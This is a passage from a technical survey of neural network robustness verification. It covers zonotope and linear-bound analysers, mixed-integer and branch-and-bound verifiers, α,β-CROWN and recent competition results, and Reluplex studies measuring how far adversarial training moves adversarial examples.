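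AI2 is older than DeepZ and handles ReLUs in a more general way, which works for boxes and polyhedra as well as zonotopes. For each neuron in turn, it splits the shape into the part where the neuron's input is at least zero and the part where it is negative. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the neuron to zero in the second. Then it encloses both parts in one new shape.

For zonotopes, both the split and the join can add spurious points. Cutting a zonotope along a plane usually produces pieces that are not zonotopes, so AI2 has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger zonotope. The union of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope either, so it also has to be enclosed in one.

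In the example, the pairs (h₁, x) form a line segment from (1, −1) to (3, 1). AI2 cuts it at (2, 0). The half where x is negative becomes the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the other half still runs from (2, 0) to (3, 1). These two segments contain exactly the pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce. The parallelogram with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 1) is a zonotope that contains both segments. The network cannot produce (2, 1), but the margin there is 0.5, so this zonotope also proves the network robust.

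AI2 can also delay the join by keeping several zonotopes. With two, it can store the two segments separately. The margin is 1.5 on one segment and runs from 0.5 to 1.5 on the other, so the combined range is exactly the network's real range. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of zonotopes, so 20 such ReLUs could produce more than a million. Gehr and colleagues therefore limit the set to N zonotopes. When it exceeds this limit, AI2 repeatedly merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres until the set is back within the limit. The running time grows only polynomially with N.

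AI2's joins were a weakness. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons and found DeepZ faster and considerably more precise.

### AI2's tests on brightened images

Gehr and colleagues measured how much the choice of shape matters by analysing the same networks with boxes, single zonotopes and sets of zonotopes. They let an attacker brighten any pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ to any value up to 1, independently of the others, while darker pixels stayed fixed. With δ = 0.2, for example, a pixel at 0.85 could take any value from 0.85 to 1. The resulting set of inputs is a box, which boxes and zonotopes both enclose exactly, so any difference between their results comes from how each shape approximates the effect of the network's layers.

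The evaluation used ten images from MNIST, ten from CIFAR-10, and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 robustness properties for each dataset. The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons.

| Shape | Proved on MNIST (of 60) | Proved on CIFAR-10 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 11 | 25 |
| Zonotope | 43 | 35 |

On the MNIST network, boxes proved 11 of the 20 properties with δ at 0.001 or 0.005, and none of the 40 with a larger δ. Zonotopes proved all of the 20 and 23 of the 40. Since the network was the same, at least 32 of the 49 failures with boxes were due to loose bounds rather than real adversarial examples. The 60 properties are not independent, because they come from only ten images and a proof for one δ also covers every smaller δ.

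The 17 properties that zonotopes failed to prove are harder to interpret because some may be false. Reluplex, an exact verifier of the time, found counterexamples to some properties of this network. According to one passage in the paper, sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 45 of the 60 properties, so at least two of the 17 were true. Another passage reports gains at each of the four largest values of δ, which would require a total of at least 47. On either count, keeping up to 64 zonotopes instead of one helped far less than replacing boxes with zonotopes.

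The advantage of zonotopes over boxes also depended on the network. On a convolutional MNIST network, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, while boxes proved none. The difference was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where both proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. The more precise analysis was still practical, taking less than ten seconds on average with single zonotopes on the fully connected MNIST networks.

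### Linear bounds

A zonotope encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Two analysers drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. One is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The other is DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Both give every hidden neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the bounds are

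$$\lambda z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, as in DeepZ. The lower line, λz, is valid for any λ from 0 to 1, because λz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

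An affine step needs no approximation, since it is already a linear equation. The analyser keeps the equation instead of turning it into an interval at once, and uses it in a procedure called back-substitution. To bound the margin from below, the analyser starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. This gives a linear function of the layer before. The analyser repeats the replacement until only the pixels remain:

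$$m(x', y) \ \ge\ a \cdot x' + c \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

The right-hand side is linear, so its smallest value over the cube follows as in Goodfellow and colleagues' example of a linear score:

$$a \cdot x + c - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

If this number is positive, the network is robust at x. Zhang and colleagues give a similar formula for other distance measures, including Euclidean distance.

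In the worked example, h₁ = x + 2 exactly, because its ReLU is always active. The neuron h₂ has a negative coefficient in the margin, so the analyser uses its upper bound, (x + 1)/2:

$$m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 \ \ge\ (x + 2) - \frac{x + 1}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

For x between −1 and 1, the smallest value of x/2 + 1 is 0.5. This is also the true minimum.

The analyser has to apply back-substitution to the margin, which is the difference between two scores, rather than to each score separately. Singh and colleagues show this on a small network with two inputs. DeepPoly finds that the first score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the difference. But the second score is the value of one hidden neuron that is also included in the first score, so it cancels in the difference. Bounding the difference directly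 gives a range from 1 to 4, which proves the network robust.

The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, with both 0 and z as lower bounds. DeepPoly keeps only one of them because keeping both would multiply the number of lower bounds during back-substitution. A neuron that adds up 20 unstable ReLUs with two lower bounds each would have over a million lower bounds.

Even with single bounds, this method takes much more computation than boxes. The two lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the analyser has to run a back-substitution for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. In a network of L layers with at most n neurons each, one back-substitution takes on the order of n²L steps, and the whole analysis takes on the order of n³L². For nine layers of 200 neurons, that is about 650 million steps, compared with about 360,000 multiplications to run the network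 once. The back-substitutions within a layer are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues report about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### Choosing the slopes

Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's proved radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. Fast-Lin and DeepZ are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks, although they compute their bounds differently. DeepPoly was more precise than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on all the benchmarks that Singh and colleagues used.

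DeepPoly is tighter than DeepZ for a ReLU whose input lies between −3 and 1. DeepZ's band has an area of 3, while the region between DeepPoly's lines has an area of 2. If the margin is this ReLU's output plus 0.5, DeepZ gives a lower bound of −0.25 because its band extends below zero. DeepPoly sets λ = 0 and obtains the exact lower bound, 0.5.

A smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee a better bound on the margin, however. We can see this by keeping the two hidden neurons of the worked example and changing the last layer, so that the margin is

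$$m' = h_2 - 0.5\,h_1 + 1.1$$

This equals ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, which has its minimum of 0.1 at x = 0. With λ = 0, the lower bound is −0.5x + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. With λ = 1, it is 0.5x + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at x = −1. Neither of DeepPoly's two options proves the network robust, but λ = 0.5 does, because it gives a lower bound of exactly 0.1. The zonotope uses this slope automatically.

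| Method | Lower bound on m | Lower bound on m′ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds, best λ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A later version of CROWN, called α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to adjust the slope λ of each unstable ReLU and raise the lower bound. For m′ the bound is 0.1 − |λ − 0.5|, so the search moves λ from either end towards 0.5. Like an attack, the search follows gradients, but a poor search does not make the result unsound, because every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The analyser can therefore stop at any point and still have a proof if the bound is positive.

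Some robust networks remain out of reach even with the best slopes. Let x again lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m'' = 0.4 - \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$$

Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0.2. At that point the upper line for ReLU(x), (x + 1)/2, equals 0.6, while ReLU(x) is only 0.2, so no choice of slope for the other ReLU gives a lower bound above −0.2. If the analyser treats negative and positive x separately, ReLU(x) is exactly 0 in the first case and exactly x in the second. The lower bounds are then 0.4 and 0.2, and the proof succeeds. Branch and bound, the method behind most exact verifiers, systematically divides the problem in this way.

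### The bounds in current tools

All three kinds of bound are still in use among the 13 tools described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds, optimises their slopes and uses branch and bound. Vibecheck, in second place, combines several methods, including zonotopes and slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN. PyRAT, in third place, and CORA, in sixth, rely on zonotopes. Agate, in last place, uses boxes and divides the input range into smaller pieces.

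Three other tools, NNV, n2v and nnenum, use star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can also include linear constraints that link the noise symbols. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nnenum team had added bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN to a tool that already used zonotopes.

The ranking is a poor guide to the quality of the bounds, because it also depends on the attacks, the branching, the hardware and the number of benchmarks each tool supports. Agate's developer attributes part of its result to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SuperSimple comes closest to testing linear bounds alone. It is a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the case. It finished ninth without branching, but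 the four tools below it were each entered in only some of the benchmarks, whereas SuperSimple was entered in all of them.

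## How exact verifiers settle the remaining cases

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's linear bounds proved 54 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools that also use branching settled all 186 properties in this benchmark, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. SuperSimple therefore failed to prove 85 true properties.

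Exact verifiers close this gap by splitting unstable ReLUs into their two linear cases. A verifier can encode the network as a mixed-integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver, or it can search the cases directly using branch and bound.

### A robust network that defeats the bounds

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.2$$

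The margin is 0.2 when x is negative, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Its minimum is 0.2, so the network is robust.

With boxes, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Linear bounds do better but also fail. The input of the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is (x + 1)/4. With λx as the lower line of the first ReLU,

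$$m \ \ge\ \lambda x - \frac{x + 1}{4} + 0.2 = (\lambda - 0.25)\,x - 0.05$$

The best slope is λ = 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.05. Using the whole triangle, with both 0 and x as lower bounds on the first ReLU, gives the same bound because both are zero at x = 0.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The affine steps of a network are linear equations and the perturbation set is a list of linear inequalities, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable a and four inequalities:

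$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If a = 0, the third inequality forces h to be zero, and the second then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then allows only inputs that are zero or positive. In both cases the remaining inequalities hold automatically because z lies between l and u. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable.

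The verifier then adds the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, and the solver searches for a counterexample, which is an image that satisfies all the constraints. If the solver proves that no such image exists, the network is robust. Encoding the highest score among the wrong classes also takes binary variables, one for each class that could have it, but the verifier can leave out any class whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. With the same constraints, the solver can instead find the minimum adversarial distortion by minimising the distance to the original image.

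Solvers begin by letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. The four inequalities for a ReLU then describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. In the example, the solver therefore starts from the bound of −0.05, reached at x = 0 with an output of 0.25 for the second ReLU.

That solution sets the second ReLU's binary variable to 0.5, which is not a whole number, so the solver creates two subproblems:

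- With a = 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and x is at most 0.5. The margin is ReLU(x) + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.
- With a = 1, the second ReLU outputs x − 0.5 and x is at least 0.5. Since ReLU(x) is at least x, the margin is at least x − (x − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7.

Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. If the constant in the margin were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the first subproblem would reach a minimum of −0.1, for example at x = 0, and the solver would return that input as a counterexample.

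### MIPVerify and the value of tight bounds

The encoding needs values of l and u for every ReLU, and the solver's speed depends heavily on them. With tight bounds, the verifier can prove more ReLUs stable, which removes binary variables, and the triangles of the rest are smaller. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 2, the triangle's height at z = 0 is about 0.1. Some earlier verifiers used bounds of equal size on both sides, here −2 and 2, which increases that height to 1.

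Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, first uses boxes to bound each ReLU's input. If the bounds prove the ReLU stable, it moves on to the next one. Otherwise it solves linear programs for the ReLU's largest and smallest possible inputs, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. It uses only boxes in the first layer, where the box bounds are exact because the pixels vary independently.

Tjeng and colleagues measured what each feature of their verifier contributes by removing the features one at a time. They ran each version at ε = 0.1 on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained for certified robustness.

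| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image | Mean number of subproblems | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound, without boxes first | 7.8 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just the perturbation set | 58 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Same limit on both sides of zero | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The third row leaves out about an hour of computation that MIPVerify did once for the network. The complete version spent 98% of its time computing bounds, and for at least half of the images the solver did not need to explore any subproblems. Much of the exact verifier's success on this network therefore came from good bounds rather than from searching through cases.

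MIPVerify was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distortions in the maximum norm. The largest network tested, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs, was also certifiably trained, and MIPVerify reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver already uses branch and bound internally, but its bounds come from general-purpose linear programming. Dedicated verifiers use the same search with bounds designed for neural networks. They keep a list of pieces of the problem, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set, and repeat three steps:

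1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for a piece, and discard the piece if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise look for a counterexample in it, and stop if there is one.
3. If neither step settles the piece, choose an unstable ReLU and divide the piece in two, one for each sign of the ReLU's input.

Once the list is empty, the verifier has proved the network robust. For ReLU networks the search has to end, because every split fixes one more ReLU. When all the ReLUs are fixed, the network is linear on that piece, so the verifier can compute its exact minimum there. If the minimum is negative, the image where it occurs is a counterexample.

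A split helps in two ways. It removes the approximation for the chosen ReLU, and it narrows the set of inputs, which can tighten the bounds of other ReLUs. The example needs both effects if the verifier splits the first ReLU, at x = 0. When x is at most 0, the first ReLU is zero. The second now has an input between −1.5 and −0.5, so it is zero as well, and the margin is exactly 0.2. When x is at least 0, the first ReLU equals x. The second has an input between −0.5 and 0.5, which lowers its upper line from (x + 1)/4 to x/2, and the margin is at least

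$$x - \frac{x}{2} + 0.2 = \frac{x}{2} + 0.2 \ \ge\ 0.2$$

If the verifier kept the old upper line for the second ReLU, the bound would still be −0.05 in both halves. Splitting the second ReLU at x = 0.5 works even with the old line, as it did in the mixed-integer program.

| Lower bound on m | No split | Split at x = 0 | Split at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Linear bounds, not recomputed after the split | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
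| Linear bounds, recomputed | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each entry is the lower of the bounds on the two pieces. The choice of ReLU matters much more in a real network, because a poor choice leaves two pieces almost as hard as the original. Splitting k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ pieces. For k = 121 that number has 37 digits, so a proof is only feasible if the verifier can discard most pieces long before all their ReLUs are fixed.

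A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the range of a ReLU. This works well for ACAS Xu, where each network has only five inputs. But halving the range of one pixel among thousands barely changes the bounds. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### α,β-CROWN on graphics processors

Solving a linear program for every piece takes too long when there are many thousands of pieces. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds and back-substitution instead. This computation is mostly matrix multiplication, and all pieces share the same weights, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of pieces at once. Each bound may be somewhat looser than the linear program's, but the verifier can examine far more pieces in the same time.

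Splits make this approach harder to apply in deeper networks. In the example, the condition x ≥ 0 only shortens the input range. In a deeper network, the condition that a hidden neuron's input is positive cuts the cube of images along a slanted or bent surface, so the simple formula for the minimum of a linear function over a cube no longer applies to the remaining region.

The β in the tool's name refers to its solution. Suppose that back-substitution gives m ≥ a·x + c and that the split requires z ≥ 0 for some neuron. For any β ≥ 0 the product βz is then zero or positive throughout the piece, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

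$$m \ \ge\ a \cdot x + c - \beta z, \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

The analyser replaces z with linear bounds on z in terms of the pixels, then minimises over the whole cube as before. In the half of the example where x ≥ 0, minimising the bound x/2 + 0.2 over the full range from −1 to 1 gives −0.3. Subtracting βx gives (0.5 − β)x + 0.2, and β = 0.5 restores the bound of 0.2. For the other half, the analyser adds βz instead of subtracting it.

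α,β-CROWN adjusts each β by gradient ascent together with the slopes λ, which are the α in its name. As with the slopes, stopping the search early cannot make the bound unsound.

The tool also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but that exclude part of the relaxation. In the example, the two ReLUs output h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is at most half of h₁ for every x between −1 and 1. Adding this inequality gives m ≥ h₁ − h₁/2 + 0.2 ≥ 0.2, which proves the network robust without any split. In a large network, it is hard to find useful inequalities among the many that hold.

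Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition includes the developers' description of a further addition, Clip-and-Verify. Within a piece, it removes the parts that the verifier has already proved safe and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons over the rest. The developers say that it cut the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, using Tjeng and colleagues' encoding.

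Some networks contain curved functions, such as the softmax in a transformer. α,β-CROWN can split the input range of such a function into shorter intervals, on which straight lines fit it more closely. But no finite number of splits makes a curve linear, so the argument that the search must end for ReLU networks does not apply to these networks.

### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

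The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of wrong classes that the bounds fail to rule out are much better guides. Their results for five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1 also show how strongly both depend on training:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out by bounds | Mean time per image |
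|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training (linear-program bound) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training (linear-program bound) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, certified training (semidefinite bound) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

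The first two networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long to verify. This ratio understates the difference, because the mean includes the 3% of images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. The network with ten times as many ReLUs, trained on the linear-program bound, took a third as long as the small adversarially trained one.

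The certifiably trained network's true robust accuracy is 95.62%, and that of its adversarially trained counterpart is between 92.79% and 95.79%, so a difference in robustness does not explain the gap.

A better explanation may be the difference between the two training losses. The upper bound that certified training minimises includes the slack from every unstable ReLU, so training can lower it by moving the inputs of the ReLUs away from zero, where they keep the same sign over the whole perturbation set. The loss that PGD finds in adversarial training does not depend on how many ReLUs are unstable. In the certifiably trained network, 65% of the ReLUs were provably inactive, compared with 18% in the adversarially trained one.

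Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is stable and outputs z. But we could replace it with two others, because

$$z = \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z) + 2$$

Both new ReLUs are unstable. The network's outputs have not changed, so its adversarial examples, PGD loss and true robust accuracy are also the same. The Relusplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that its developers made harder to verify in this general way, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the networks' outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, and SuperSimple settled 52.

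Incomplete bounds can be very loose on networks that were not trained for them. For several small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact minimum distortion, averaged over 100 images, with the lower bounds from four incomplete methods, including Fast-Lin. In the maximum norm, the best of these bounds was less than half the true value, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. These methods date from 2018 or earlier, but CROWN's improvement of up to 26% over Fast-Lin would not close a gap this large.

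A network with certified training can still be hard for some verifiers, as the last row of the table shows. That network was trained with a semidefinite relaxation, whose bounds depend less directly on stable ReLUs. Almost 60% of its ReLUs were unstable, and MIPVerify took longer on it than on any of the other networks. The semidefinite method certified 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. Within a fixed time limit, an incomplete verifier that matches the training can therefore be more useful than a complete one.

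Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training loss that rewards stable ReLUs. They also found that networks with many zero weights were easier to verify. Both changes could in principle make an adversarially trained network easier to prove robust without changing its robustness.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound. The 2026 results also fit that description. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points out of 2,400 in the main track, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

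α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The overall share of 94% hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
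| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Verifiers have clearly improved on the oldest problems. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days each, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The choice of images alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

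The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty here. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 instances allow changes to only a single pixel. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have millions of parameters, but they were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes proofs easier. However, the organisers of these two benchmarks removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the shares in the table are not certified accuracies.

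The vision transformers are a better test of adversarial training. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and most of their robustness comes from PGD training, although one was also trained with a small box-bound term in its loss. At ε = 1/255, the benchmark's designers removed the images on which PGD succeeded with 1,000 restarts and those that a simple linear-bound method could prove robust. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds per image and found no counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool has confirmed the additional 77, and the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof because its designers removed the images with known counterexamples.

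The sentence classifiers were also adversarially trained, on the same regions of input space that the benchmark examines. Each classifier has only 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled every instance. The verifiers proved 418 instances and found counterexamples for 662, so the classifiers still made errors in 61% of the regions tested.

Proofs are hardest to obtain for the binarised traffic-sign networks, whose activations jump between two values. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any of the 45 instances.

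Certified training does not eliminate time-outs either. For a new benchmark, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs alone would take about 35 days in sequence. The benchmark contains 60 of these images, chosen to include many hard ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, while SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

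Time-outs were most common for the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But even with 1,000 seconds per image, the leading verifier timed out on some images, and these may also be robust. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network, so the wide network could be the more robust one.

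## The first sound comparisons of defences

To prove that network A is more robust than network B, an evaluator needs a lower bound on A's robustness from an analyser that exceeds an upper bound on B's from an attack. Early comparisons of defences relied mostly on attacks, and many defences that did well in them later failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which stop attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

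PGD adversarial training could have had the same flaw, since it minimises the loss on inputs that an attack finds. Two early studies tested it with sound analysers. One used an exact verifier on a tiny network, and the other used zonotopes on a larger one.

### Measuring the smallest distortion with Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, asked whether PGD training moves adversarial examples further from the original inputs or only hides them from known attacks. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programs to networks with ReLUs. Exact verification was then limited to networks with a few hundred neurons, so they trained a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97% accuracy on MNIST. They then produced a second version with PGD adversarial training.

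They picked ten test images and used the nine other digits as targets for each, which gave 90 cases per network. In each case, they looked for the smallest distortion, in the maximum norm, that makes the network answer with the target digit.

Reluplex answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether any image within distance δ of the original receives the target label. The researchers turned these answers into a distance by repeatedly halving the search range, starting from the distance of an adversarial example that an attack had found. They stopped when the range was no wider than 0.001 and recorded its upper end. An initial distance of 0.040 would take six queries.

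Each query is slow, so it helps to start from a close adversarial example. The researchers obtained theirs from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to minimise

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

Here d is the distance from the original image, t is the target digit and f gives the class scores. The second term falls to zero once the target has the highest score, and the constant c sets the weight of this term relative to the distance.

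Reluplex often ran out of time. In those cases the researchers recorded the smallest distance at which they had found an adversarial example, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

| | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 38 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Mean smallest distortion, solved cases | 0.038 | 0.193 |
| Mean smallest distortion, 35 cases solved for both networks | 0.039 | 0.165 |
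| Mean over all 90 cases, with upper bounds for unsolved ones | 0.061 | 0.203 |

On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training increased the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues call this an improvement of 423%, but 423% is the ratio of the two means, so the increase is 323%. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

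The researchers repeated the measurements with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Reluplex can handle absolute values because |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, but this encoding adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. With the L1 distance, Reluplex solved only six cases for the ordinary network and 64 for the adversarially trained one, so the researchers based their comparison on the maximum norm.

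### The effect of the unsolved cases

The 35 cases are not a random sample of the 90, because for the ordinary network Reluplex mostly finished when the adversarial examples were close. The published averages imply that the attack's examples averaged 0.042 away in the 38 solved cases and about 0.078 in the 52 unsolved ones. Leaving out the unsolved cases therefore makes the ordinary network look weaker than it was. It also lowers the mean for the adversarially trained network, but by a smaller proportion, so the factor of 4.2 is probably too high.

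Dividing the two means over all 90 cases gives 3.3. This isn't a reliable estimate either, because both means contain upper bounds. We can, however, use them to work out a minimum for the true factor. Even if the smallest distortion were zero in all nine unsolved cases for the adversarially trained network, its mean over the 90 cases would be

$$\frac{81 \times 0.193 + 9 \times 0}{90} \approx 0.174$$

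The ordinary network's mean is at most 0.061. The factor is at least 2.8 after allowing for rounding and the search's tolerance of 0.001.

The same reasoning gives a maximum factor of about 13, which would require every unsolved distortion for the ordinary network to be zero. A more realistic estimate is about 3.5, which assumes that the attack overestimated the distance by the same proportion in the unsolved cases as in the solved ones. Leaving out the unsolved cases exaggerated the benefit, but the benefit is large whatever the unsolved distances are.

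Carlini and colleagues believed this was the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable had increased robustness. The bound of 2.8 supports that claim for these 90 cases. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain so large a factor, although the researchers trained only one network of each kind. In Le and Cao's later experiment with ten digit classifiers, the typical radius varied between seeds by only about a seventh.

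The averages are less informative about local robustness, which depends on the nearest adversarial example with any wrong label. Suppose that an image needs a change of 0.03 to become a "5" and 0.20 to become any of the eight other wrong digits. The mean over the nine targets is 0.18, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only 0.03. If adversarial training doubled the eight larger distances and reduced the smallest to 0.02, the mean would almost double while the image became less robust. Distances did fall in seven cases, and the published averages do not show whether any of these was the smallest distance for its image.

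Ten images are also too few to estimate certified accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues recognised when they called for evaluations on large sets of points. Tjeng and colleagues later determined whether an adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs was robust at each of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

### How close the attack came to the optimum

Exact distances also make it possible to judge attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack and showed that it found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks on every dataset tested. But comparing attacks with each other can't show whether even closer examples exist. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find examples that were, on average, about 12% closer than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

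This average was nearly the same for both networks, at 12.3% for the ordinary network and 11.2% for the adversarially trained one on the 35 shared cases. If PGD training had mainly made adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find, the gap would have been wider for the adversarially trained network. The researchers concluded that the training had not overfitted to the attack, and their evidence supports this for the cases Reluplex solved. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3 instead of 4.2 on those 35 cases.

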